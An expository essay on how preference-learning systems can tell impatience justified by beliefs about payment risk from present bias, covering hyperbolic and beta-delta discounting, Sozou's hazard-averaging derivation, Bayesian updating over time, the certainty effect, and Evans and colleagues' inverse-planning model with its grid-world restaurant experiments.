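# Telling justified impatience from present bias in preference learning

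## Impatience, present bias and beliefs about risk

Preference learning means working out what people want from what they do, usually so that a computer system can recommend things to them or act for them. This is particularly hard for choices about time. Someone who takes a small reward now over a larger one later may be giving in to temptation or may doubt that the later reward will ever arrive, and the choice looks the same to an observer either way.

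Suppose someone offers Petra 100 euros today or 110 euros in a week, and she takes the 100. They then offer her 100 euros in 30 days or 110 euros in 37 days, and she prefers the 110. Both offers give her ten more euros for waiting seven more days, but the second pays out 30 days later. Psychologists and economists have found this reversal in many experiments, and it has several possible explanations.

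### What might explain Petra's answers

She may just like getting things sooner, but care less about this the further off they are. Greene's *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes a person who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow, but two cookies in eight days over one in seven. With seven days to wait anyway, this person no longer cares about getting a cookie a day earlier. Someone could have that preference and be quite content with it.

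Another possible explanation is risk. Petra may doubt that she will get the money next week, because the payer could go bankrupt or disappear before then. Taking the money today avoids that risk. In the second pair, both payments are in the future, so her doubt counts against both and the extra ten euros can decide her choice.

The bias explanation is that she has present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards that makes people abandon plans they made earlier and still endorse on reflection. A fourth possibility is that she is wrong about the payment, perhaps because she has confused a reliable payer with an unreliable one. Her choice then follows from a belief about risk, as in the risk explanation, but the belief is false.

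Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, review many other possible explanations, including distorted perception of time and rough proportional reasoning (one day feels longer next to no delay than next to a hundred days). They prefer the neutral term "present focus" for the whole family because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, add that a later payment may be more trouble to collect. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) uses randomly varying discounting to account for similar pairs of choices.

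O'Donoghue and Rabin also point out that people discount enjoyment, and a payment brings no enjoyment until it is spent. If Petra could borrow freely and trusted the payer, she should take the 110 euros whatever her tastes, because hardly any loan costs ten percent a week. The example therefore works only if she spends the money roughly when she gets it.

Petra gave both answers on the same day, so she has not changed her mind about anything. To see a reversal, someone would have to ask her again on day 30, when the 100 euros are immediate. Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) that a real reversal needs two dates, and that most experiments ask their questions on one. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin trace part of the confusion to the term "hyperbolic discounting", which some writers use for a difference between two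 decisions and others for a change over time within one decision. Petra's answers are evidence only of a difference between two decisions, so they are consistent with present bias but do not establish it.

### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight a person gives to a reward delayed by t days, with d(0) = 1. If d(7) = 0.9, then 110 euros in a week are worth 99 euros to her today.

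Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion for each unit of delay:

d(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1.

This form cannot produce Petra's answers. Her first choice requires 100 > 110 × δ⁷. Her second requires 100 × δ³⁰ < 110 × δ³⁷, and dividing both sides by δ³⁰ gives 100 < 110 × δ⁷, which contradicts the first. Economists like the form because of this cancellation. If a person uses the same discount function at every date, exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passage of time alone never reverses a plan, a result the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955.

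Even Petra's first answer is hard to reconcile with exponential discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that small discounts over short delays compound into absurdly large ones over long delays. An exponential discounter who turns down an extra ten percent for waiting a week would value 100 euros a year from now at less than 70 cents.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones:

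d(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Any k between 1/70 and 1/40 per day yields both of Petra's answers. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or beta-delta discounting, gets a similar effect with a single drop between now and everything later:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = β × δᵗ for every t greater than 0.

Here δ is long-run patience and β, when it is below 1, is an extra penalty on anything that is not immediate. The formula becomes exponential again when β = 1. If δ = 1, any β below 10/11 fits Petra's choices. Economists first adopted this version largely because it is easy to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin now think it also captures the psychology better, because nearly all of the effect seems to concern the present moment.

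### Hazard and survival

The risk explanation uses a survival function and a hazard rate. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a promised reward is still available after a delay t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears, given that it has not disappeared so far. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat all of it. The hazard rate on a given day is the chance that the crows come that day if they have not come already.

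Said (2018) writes in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a reward with a 60 percent chance of arriving should be valued at 60 percent of what it would be worth in hand. So if someone is perfectly patient and judges gambles by their average payoff, their discount function d(t) equals the survival function S(t). The proportional rate at which the discount function falls, −d′(t)/d(t), is then the hazard rate. A constant hazard λ gives S(t) = e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting requires a hazard that falls with the delay, as k/(1 + kt), and a person who is unsure how risky the payer is can reasonably discount this way.

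The table lists three discount functions, each of which can be read either as a taste or bias or as a belief about risk. The last three columns give present values in euros. Petra compares the first value with 100 euros now, and the other two with each other.

| As a taste or bias | As a belief about risk | 110 in 7 days | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 37 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.985 per day | 1.5% chance of loss each day | 99.0 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
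| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 per day | Hazard of 2% a day at first, 1.25% by day 30 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.85, δ = 1 | 15% chance that any postponed payment never comes | 93.5 | 85.0 | 93.5 |

The exponential row predicts Petra's second answer incorrectly, and the other two rows predict both answers correctly. But the two readings give identical numbers within each row, so nobody could tell from these two choices whether she penalises delay by 15 percent or thinks that 15 percent of promises fail.

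### Naive and sophisticated agents

A discount function does not by itself determine how a person plans, because planning also depends on how they expect to choose later. The beta-delta version of Petra, with β = 0.85 and δ = 1, intends today to wait for the 110 euros on day 37. On day 30, the 100 euros are immediate and the 110 are worth only 93.5 to her, so she takes the 100.

If she is naive, she believes on day 0 that she will carry out her plan, so she has no reason to protect it. If she is sophisticated, she correctly predicts that she will change her mind, and may ask the payer on day 0 to remove the 100-euro option, which economists call commitment. People in between know they have the problem but underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that at least some naivety is needed to explain familiar behaviour. For example, neither an exponential discounter nor a sophisticated person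 would announce hundreds of times that the diet starts tomorrow.

### Running a model of choice backwards

A preference learner starts with a model that assigns a probability to each thing a person might do, given what the person wants and believes. It then observes what the person did and looks for the wants that would have made those actions likely.

In machine learning, recovering a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and its older counterpart in economics. Both fields assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from some randomness. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance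 and hills. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better on the developers' overall measure of quality.

Inverse planning is the corresponding idea in cognitive science. It usually starts with a prior probability for each combination of wants and beliefs, then raises the probability of the combinations that would have led to the observed actions. To allow for slips, most such systems include softmax noise, which means that a person is assumed to pick better options more often, but not always. One parameter sets how reliably the person picks the better options.

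The preferences a system infers depend heavily on its forward model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that treats people as rational apart from random slips may predict the smoking very well and still wrongly conclude that the smoker values it. Adding more noise does not help much, because the smoker errs in the same direction every day. The same problem arises in studying language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) warns that assuming perfect maximisation risks mistaking a model's decision errors for its preferences, and it estimates the two together.

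A system whose model contains only exponential discounting and noise must treat one of Petra's two answers as a mistake. If the model also includes hyperbolic discounting but nothing about the payer, the system will infer that she discounts hyperbolically, however weak the payer's finances are. It cannot infer an explanation that its designers left out of the model. Evans and colleagues therefore built a model that included both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and inferred these jointly with the person's preferences. They found that several explanations often fit the same small set of actions.

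### Two senses of "justified"

Petra's impatience could be justified in the sense that it is the best response to her beliefs. If she is otherwise patient, she is right to take the 100 euros today whenever she thinks the chance of non-payment within the week is above 1 in 11.

Whether her belief about the risk is reasonable is a separate question. Suppose she thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the payer won't pay. If this payer has failed to pay her 3 times in 20, her estimate is reasonable. If it comes from a bad mood or a story about some other company, her choice still follows correctly from her belief, but she has little evidence for that belief. Even a reasonable estimate can be wrong, since the payer may have fixed whatever caused the three failures without telling her.

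Impatience counts as "justified" here only if the choice is the best response to the person's beliefs about risk and those beliefs, whether or not they are true, are reasonable given the person's evidence.

The same problem arises in psychiatry, where studies have found steeper discounting in people with depression, schizophrenia, mania and several other conditions. In *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) propose that many of these people have a heightened sense of how uncertain later rewards are, or of what they lose by waiting. If that is right, their impatience is a sensible response to what they expect, but the expectation may be wrong and may harm them. So even a learner that correctly traces a choice to a belief about risk has shown only that the choice is justified in the narrower sense. To judge the belief,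 the learner also needs to know what evidence the person has seen.

If Petra doubts the payment, she needs security or information, such as a guarantee, a deposit with a third party, or the payer's record. With a guarantee, the 110 euros are worth 110 to her and she waits. If she has present bias, a guarantee changes nothing, because she already expected the money to arrive. She could instead use help keeping to her plan, such as an arrangement that takes the early option away. Ericson and Laibson note that a person who discounts only for risk has no self-control problem and no use for such an arrangement; other things equal, she wants more options. They compare a misperception to an optical illusion, which people try to correct once they know of it, rather than restricting their own future choices.

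### Whether discounting is an error at all

Some philosophers and economists dispute that discounting, hyperbolic or otherwise, is a mistake. Greene distinguishes three positions. Time neutralists think it is irrational to care less about a pleasure merely because it is further off. Most social scientists allow discounting as long as it is consistent over time, which in practice means exponential. Permissivists allow inconsistent discounting too. Callender argues for the permissive view, partly because tastes, information and circumstances change over time, so it is too demanding to require that people never depart from an earlier preference. Greene replies that Callender's arguments work well against the social scientists but don't affect the neutralist position. That seems right, since anyone who allows two people to discount at different rates needs a reason why one person must keep the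 same rate for life.

A related argument concerns personal identity. The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, suggest that a person may feel only loosely connected to a distant future self, and that how much to care about that self is a question of values rather than rationality. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best case for discounting, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit.

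The three camps do not dispute discounting for risk. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes John Rawls, as strict a neutralist as any, saying that a nearer advantage may count for more when it is more certain or more probable. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought a person of perfect good sense would give time itself no weight, made the same allowance for uncertainty. So if Petra has good grounds to doubt the payer, all three camps can accept her first choice. They disagree about whatever impatience remains once the payment is safe. Given the definition of present bias, a learner can look there for a plan that Petra made, still endorses, and fails to keep, which is a more specific sign than a departure from the exponential curve.

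## How a belief about risk produces a hyperbolic discount curve

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how a perfectly patient person should value a promise when they don't know how risky it is. Under one simple assumption about their uncertainty, the promise's value follows exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt). So Petra could give both of her answers without any present bias or any preference for getting money early. She and a present-biased person start to differ only as the payment dates come closer.

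### Averaging over possible hazards

Suppose first that Petra knows the risk, and that it is a constant hazard λ. She then discounts exponentially, with the survival function S(t) = e^(−λt). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that this is the only survival function without memory, meaning that a promise that has already lasted a month is exactly as likely to last another week as a new promise is to last its first week.

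Petra probably doesn't know λ. Suppose she thinks that half of all payers have a hazard of 0.5 percent a day and the other half 3.5 percent, for an average of 2 percent, and she can't tell which kind she is dealing with. Her overall chance of payment is the average of the two survival probabilities, and the average of two different exponential curves is not exponential. Most promises from the risky payers fail within 30 days. About 71 percent of the promises that remain come from reliable payers, so the average hazard has fallen from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent.

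Sozou used a continuous range of hazards instead of two. He assumed an exponential prior, which makes small hazards more likely than large ones:

f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), with mean k.

As Story and colleagues set out, the overall chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

S(t) = ∫ f(λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

The integral of e^(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, and here a = t + 1/k. So

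S(t) = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 0.02 per day, this is the hyperbolic curve that fitted both of Petra's answers. Dasgupta and Maskin remark that there is usually no reason to expect a hazard to decline over time, but Sozou's argument doesn't assume that it does. Each payer's hazard stays constant, and only Petra's estimate of it falls as she considers promises that have lasted longer.

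The shape of the curve depends on the prior. *Why wait?* (2026) derives the "generalised hyperbola" from priors in the gamma family, which includes the exponential distribution.

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt/n)ⁿ,

where k is again the mean hazard and a larger n means less uncertainty about it. Setting n = 1 gives Sozou's curve, and as n grows without limit the curve becomes exponential. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Programs of this kind normally discount exponentially, which amounts to assuming that they know the hazard exactly.

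The table gives Petra's valuations, in euros, under four beliefs that all have an average hazard of 2 percent a day.

| Belief about the daily hazard | 110 in 7 days | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 37 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 95.6 | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| Gamma prior, n = 2 | 96.1 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Either 0.5% or 3.5%, equally likely | 96.2 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Exponential prior | 96.5 | 62.5 | 63.2 |

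She takes the 100 euros today in every row, but in her second answer she waits for the later 110 only in the last two rows. So her second answer depends on both how large she thinks the hazard is and how uncertain she is about it.

Schultheis and colleagues prove that under 1/(1 + kt), the discount curve produced by the exponential prior, an endless steady stream of rewards has infinite value, because the prior gives so much weight to hazards near zero. Petra could reasonably hold this prior about a payment next month, but hardly about an income that goes on forever.

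### Other causes of the same curve

It is just as easy to go from a curve to a belief. Take any discount function that starts at 1 and falls smoothly, and define a hazard h(t) = −d′(t)/d(t). Because d(t) is falling, h(t) is never negative, so it is a possible hazard rate. The survival function for that hazard is

S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du) = exp(ln d(t) − ln d(0)) = d(t), with u running from 0 to t.

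So for every such curve, a perfectly patient person who believed in that hazard would make exactly the same choices. This works for beta-delta discounting too, despite its sudden drop after day 0. If the curve levels off above zero, that level is the chance that the reward never disappears.

A learner could therefore ask Petra about every possible delay on a single day, plot her curve perfectly, and still not know what caused it. Her impatience may also have more than one cause. Halevy points out in *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) that an observer sees only the sum of a person's pure impatience and their hazard rate. Suppose a learner has measured Petra's curve out to 37 days, where she discounts at about 1.15 percent a day. Her pure impatience could be any constant rate from zero to 1.15 percent a day, with doubt about the payer making up the rest.

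Some explanations of the curve involve neither default nor present bias. Story and colleagues show that simple interest produces it. If Petra could invest money at 2 percent a day without reinvesting the interest, 100 euros would grow to 100 × (1 + 0.02t) after t days, so she should divide a payment due in t days by 1 + 0.02t. An animal that tries to get the most food per hour also discounts hyperbolically if even an "immediate" meal takes a little time to get.

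Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the same curve for perfectly patient people who forecast the future imprecisely. These people combine a noisy estimate of how good a later event will be with a prior expectation, and sensibly give noisier estimates less weight. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + αt), where α measures how fast the noise grows. These people doubt their own forecasts, but may be quite sure that the payer will pay.

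### What Petra does on day 30

Now suppose that the 30 days pass. The payer is still in business, and both promises still stand.

A promise with hazard λ survives s days with probability e^(−λs). By Bayes' rule, Petra multiplies her prior by this probability and rescales the result. The product is proportional to e^(−λ(s + 1/k)), which is another exponential distribution, with mean

1/(s + 1/k) = k/(1 + ks).

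After 30 days without a loss, her average estimate of the hazard has fallen from 2 percent a day to 0.02/1.6 = 1.25 percent. She now values 110 euros in 7 days at 110/(1 + 0.0125 × 7) = 101.1 euros, so she turns down the 100 and waits, as she planned.

A present-biased person with the same curve doesn't update anything. The curve describes how they feel about delay, and it starts again from the present each day. On day 30 they value 110 euros in 7 days at 96.5, so they take the 100. The table shows both people's values in euros on each day.

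| Day | Doubting: 100 on day 30 | Doubting: 110 on day 37 | Biased: 100 on day 30 | Biased: 110 on day 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 96.5 |

The biased person becomes indifferent on day 10 and prefers the 100 from then on, well before any money is due. Dasgupta and Maskin write that Sozou's updating person should become even more resolved to wait, and the gap in euros between the two values does grow, from 0.7 to 1.1. But each day of survival raises both values by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the doubting Petra never changes her mind.

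Halevy proves that under any pattern of hazards, rising or falling, a person who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility keeps to their plans if and only if their pure taste for earlier rewards is exponential. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, concludes that combining a changing or unknown hazard with expected utility can't produce broken plans, although researchers in psychology and biology had tried to explain them that way. Most of these researchers had described differences between answers given on the same day rather than broken plans.

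In Halevy's more extreme example, some promises are genuine and the rest are empty. If Petra thinks 15 percent of promises are empty, she starts with the same values as the beta-delta discounter with β = 0.85. But once she learns on day 30 that the payer is genuine, she values 110 euros in a week at the full 110, not 93.5.

Omar Azfar extended Sozou's model in 1999 to people who also have a constant taste for earlier rewards. Halevy reports that in Azfar's version, too, the apparent discount rate falls with delay while the person's decisions stay consistent over time. If Petra's pure impatience is ρ per day, her discount function is

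d(t) = e^(−ρt)/(1 + kt).

If ρ is 0.1 percent and k is still 0.02, then on day 0 she values the two later payments at 60.7 and 60.9 euros, so she plans to wait for the 110. On day 30 the 110 is worth 100.4 euros to her, so she still waits. If ρ were above about 0.16 percent, she would take the 100 in both pairs and would plan to from the start.

Azfar also noticed that if the person is uncertain about their discount rate instead of the hazard, the same averaging gives the same curve, but their choices become inconsistent over time. This is probably because a promise's survival is evidence about the payer, while Petra learns nothing about what her discount rate ought to be from a month passing, so her curve starts again each day.

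### When the belief does not carry over

Petra's patience on day 30 depends on what she has learned by then. Suppose a new payer offers her 100 euros that day or 110 a week later. She knows nothing about this payer, so her estimate is back at 2 percent, the 110 is worth 96.5 to her, and she takes the 100. An observer who records only dates and amounts might conclude that she has abandoned her plan to wait, but nobody had made her this promise before. Her response to a new promise from the old payer would depend on whether she thinks the risk comes from the payer or from the particular deal.

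She also needs to be able to see whether a promise has failed. If a bankrupt payer would look healthy until the day the money was due, she learns nothing from 30 days without bad news. If one company owes her the 100 and an unrelated company owes her the 110, receiving the first payment is no evidence about the second.

People may not update their beliefs about risk even when they should. Halevy suggests that they bring a rule of thumb about broken promises into experiments and can't drop it when an experimenter describes the payment as certain. Similarly, Dasgupta and Maskin think that urges shaped by evolution lead to good choices in typical situations and bad ones in unusual situations. Animals can learn to work around these urges, as pigeons do when they commit in advance to the larger reward. A habit like this may have begun as a sensible response to risk, but someone who keeps it after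 the risk is gone, and breaks their plans because of it, behaves like a present-biased person.

Changing one's mind can also be the best response to risk, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, which adds a chance that a reward arrives early. Suppose the hazard is a known 1.5 percent a day and, seen from day 0, each payment also has a 1 percent chance of arriving on any given day before it is due. On day 0 Petra values the 100 at 68.8 euros and the 110 at 71.0, so she plans to wait for the 110. If neither has come early by day 30, most of the days on which the 110 could have come early have passed. The 110 is now worth 99.6 euros, so she is right to take the 100. If early payment had been impossible, she would have preferred the 100 from the start. A learner that treats every reversal as a sign of present bias will therefore sometimes be wrong, although this kind of reversal requires uncertainty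 about when a reward will come as well as whether it will.

Sozou's argument works less well when the danger is Petra's own death, since the risk of dying rises with age. Halevy shows that her estimate of that risk could still fall if she is unsure how frail she is and survives long enough to learn that she is healthier than she feared. But with an exponential prior over frailty, her estimate falls only if the yearly risk of death she expects at the start is larger than the rate at which that risk grows. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, or grow about 9 percent a year, so she would have to start out expecting about a 9 percent chance of dying each year. A more skewed prior would allow a lower figure. Doubts about payers are a more plausible source of a falling hazard.

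*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's hypothesis into two assumptions: people think the chance of payment declines hyperbolically with delay, and they value a reward at its amount times that chance. People's stated probabilities suggest that the first may be true, but the second may still fail because of people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Petra is averse to risk, and her satisfaction from a sum of money is proportional to its square root. She then takes 100 euros today over 110 euros in a week if she thinks the chance of non-payment is above 4.7 percent, about half the risk-neutral threshold of 1 in 11.

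A learner that ignores the curvature of Petra's utility function will get her beliefs badly wrong. If she is risk-neutral, her two answers imply a k between 1.4 and 2.5 percent a day. If she has square-root utility, they imply a k between 0.70 and 0.88 percent a day, a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

### Extra weight on certainty

So far Petra has maximised expected utility, but many people don't. They may prefer a sure gain to a larger, slightly risky one, then switch to the larger gain when the chances of both shrink by the same proportion. Psychologists call this the common ratio effect, or the certainty effect when the safer option starts out certain. A person who maximises expected utility would never switch, because the common factor cancels, much as a common delay cancels under exponential discounting.

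Halevy built a theory of impatience on this similarity in 2008, on the basis that only the present is certain and every later reward carries some risk. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, give the resulting discount function as

D(t) = δᵗ × g((1 − r)ᵗ).

Here r is a constant chance of loss per period, δ is ordinary patience, and g turns a probability into the weight the person gives it, with g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, the discount function is exponential. If the person gives extra weight to certainty, their impatience is greatest at the present.

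Suppose Petra has no taste for earlier money (δ = 1) and believes the hazard is 0.5 percent a day. By expected value, 110 euros in a week are worth 106.2, so she should wait rather than take 100 today. But if she also takes 10 percent off the value of anything uncertain, so that g(p) = 0.9p whenever p is below 1, the 110 is worth 95.6 and she takes the 100. When the choice is between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 37, both payments are uncertain and lose the 10 percent. They are worth 77.4 and 82.2, so she plans to wait. These are beta-delta preferences with β = 0.9. Because she already knows the hazard, she learns nothing as the days pass. On day 30 the 100 is certain and the 110 is worth 95.6 again, so she abandons her plan.

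Saito shows an exact equivalence for a person who discounts only because of risk. He works in continuous time and assumes that today's reward is certain and that the chance of getting a later one falls continuously towards zero as the delay grows. Such a person reverses plans in the hyperbolic way if and only if they show the common ratio effect. They reverse plans in the quasi-hyperbolic way, when the earlier reward becomes immediate, if and only if they show the certainty effect. If they maximise expected utility, they don't reverse plans.

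Halevy's 2008 paper and a 2011 comment by Saito both claimed that, in models that divide time into whole periods, impatience that is greatest at the present implies a certainty effect. Chakraborty and colleagues give a counterexample. The usual definition of this impatience considers only one-period delays, but the inference requires the same pattern for delays of every length. Even then, it yields only a weak form of the certainty effect. The certainty effect does, however, imply greater impatience at the present.

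These theorems assume that people treat delay as risk, so they aren't evidence that people do. Some experimental evidence supports the assumption. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) found that the discount rates of people who distort probabilities more also tend to fall more steeply with delay. In some experiments, present bias nearly vanished when the immediate reward was also risky. But Saito notes that other experiments found no correlation between probability distortion and how steeply discount rates fall. He also leaves open whether something else, such as temptation, causes both patterns.

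This version of Petra is hard to classify as either doubtful or biased. She has a belief about risk, which may be accurate, but a risk of 0.5 percent a day doesn't justify taking the 100. The 10 percent she takes off reflects her attitude to risk, and better information about the payer's record wouldn't remove it. A guarantee that made the later payment certain would, and in this respect she resembles someone who doubts the payer. Without a guarantee she breaks her plan on day 30, as a present-biased person would.

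That counts as present bias, caused by her dislike of uncertainty, if she later regrets taking the 100 and still endorses her plan to wait. She might instead decide on reflection that a sure 100 euros is better than an almost sure 110, in which case she no longer endorses the plan she broke and the choice isn't present bias. To represent either case, a learner needs to estimate the weight she puts on certainty separately from her belief about the hazard.

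## Inferring wants, beliefs and bias together by inverse planning

To separate Petra's doubts from her present bias, a learner has to estimate both at once, along with how much she wants the money. Evans and colleagues built a learner that does this for a simpler kind of belief, about which restaurants are open. It describes a person by five quantities and works out which combinations of them would have made the person's actions likely. It would need a small addition to represent Petra's doubt about the payer, because it doesn't model beliefs about whether a reward will disappear over time.

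### The five parts of the model

An agent in the model, meaning a simulated person, is a list of five things:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α).

The belief p(s) is the probability the agent assigns to each state s the world might be in, such as one where the noodle shop is open. The utility function U gives a number to each action in each state. The type Y records whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. k is the discount parameter in 1/(1 + kt), and α controls the softmax noise. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the best option.

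Economists use the same softmax formula but often interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust explain that these economists assume the observer sees only part of what the person sees, so a choice that is exactly right for the person can look random to the observer. Petra might take the 100 euros because her boiler broke that morning. On this reading, a low α means that the observer is missing a lot, not that Petra is careless.

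For an agent who knows the state of the world and doesn't discount, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is what the agent expects to do there, and E is an average over the possibilities. The formula contains itself: to value one step, the agent imagines the next step and values that in the same way, and so on until the episode ends. The probability of choosing an action is then proportional to e^(α × EU).

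In the most common version of this model, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes under the name Boltzmann rationality, the discounting is exponential at a fixed rate. Evans and colleagues keep the softmax rule but make the discounting hyperbolic. They do this by adding a counter j for how far ahead the agent is looking:

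EU(s, a, j) = U(s, a)/(1 + kj) + E[EU(s′, a′, j + 1)].

Each imagined step adds one to j, so the agent divides later rewards by a larger number. Whenever the agent takes a real action, j resets to 0.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the value of j that they use to predict a′. A naive agent predicts its next action with j + 1, as if its future self will still measure delays from now. A sophisticated agent uses j = 0, the value it will actually use when it chooses that action.

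Suppose Petra is present-biased with k = 0.02 per day, and ignore the noise. On day 0 she imagines herself on day 30, choosing between 100 euros at once and 110 a week later. If she is naive, her imagined self compares 62.5 with 63.2 and waits. If she is sophisticated, her imagined self compares 100 with 96.5 and takes the 100. Valued on day 0, that choice would lose her about 0.7 euros, so she would pay up to that much to have the earlier option removed.

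An agent that is unsure about the state of the world averages these values over its belief p(s), and updates p(s) by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its plans allow for what it may learn on the way, such as that a door is closed.

### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues tried the model on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Branch D1 is close to the starting point, and D2 is on the shortest route to the cafe. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

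Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, but stops to eat at D2. This is strange whatever she wants, because D1 was nearer. Beth walks to the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce both walks, as in this example with invented numbers. Let k = 1 per step. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, and a meal at the cafe is worth 24 one step after arrival. The table gives the discounted values at two points on the walk.

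| Destination | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, 2 steps from the start | 2.3 | – |
| D2, 3 steps from the start | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Cafe by the short route, 5 steps | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Cafe by the long route, 7 steps | 2.7 | – |

Alice is naive. She heads for the cafe because it has the highest value at the start, 3.4, but at D2 she finds she would rather have the doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 1.7 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. Without the long route, she would go straight to D1.

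Both walks require the cafe meal to be worth more than a doughnut, but not too much more. Alice's walk requires a value between about 16 and 32, and Beth's requires one between 21 and 32. Above 32, either of them could walk past D2 without stopping.

### From the walk back to the walker

The learner starts with the walk and uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The likelihood P(actions | θ) is the product of the softmax probabilities of the steps. For the prior P(θ), Evans and colleagues give each of the five parts an independent uniform distribution within fixed limits. They write the agent as a short program, divide the continuous quantities into a grid, and try every combination.

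Inverse planning produces a probability for each combination of wants, beliefs and bias, rather than a single best guess about each. If the learner is given that Alice's beliefs about the restaurants are accurate, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, a higher utility for doughnuts requires a higher utility for the cafe.

Beth's walk becomes more ambiguous if the Noodle Shop is closed and the learner doesn't know whether she knew that. She may have been avoiding temptation, or choosing noisily, or she may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. The inferences about her beliefs and her tastes depend on each other. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

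In a third example, the same person makes three trips, two to the Donut Store and one to the cafe by Beth's long route. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, with a margin of 0.05. We would expect someone who likes the cafe but gives in to temptation to make the two visits to the Donut Store, whereas someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take the long route to the cafe. A learner that allows for noise but not for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as a random error, so its predictions of later trips are vague.

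Still, 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on how much noise the learner expects. Evans and colleagues found that the figure rises if the prior makes heavy noise less likely.

### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared their learner with people's judgments because an invented walker has no real wants to check the learner against. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker liked the cafe, and then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

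In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the walker knew. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of a walk like Alice's, and 40 of a walk like Beth's. The same three explanations ranked highest for the people and the model. For both, false beliefs and simple preferences (perhaps she hadn't heard of D1, or liked D2 better) also ranked above time inconsistency.

The model does this because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, as in the table above, and Bayesian inference penalises explanations that need such fine tuning. But in Petra's case, the same range of hyperbolic parameters fits her two day-0 answers whether the parameter describes a belief or a bias, so neither explanation gains an advantage unless the learner's prior favours one.

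In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which restaurant the person preferred. Fifty-four percent chose the cafe, close to the model's 59 percent. Evans and colleagues give a 95 percent margin of 7 points, but for 50 people answering one question each, the margin should be about 14. Even with the smaller margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It is better evidence that people don't just count visits, since if they did, nearly everyone should have chosen the Donut Store.

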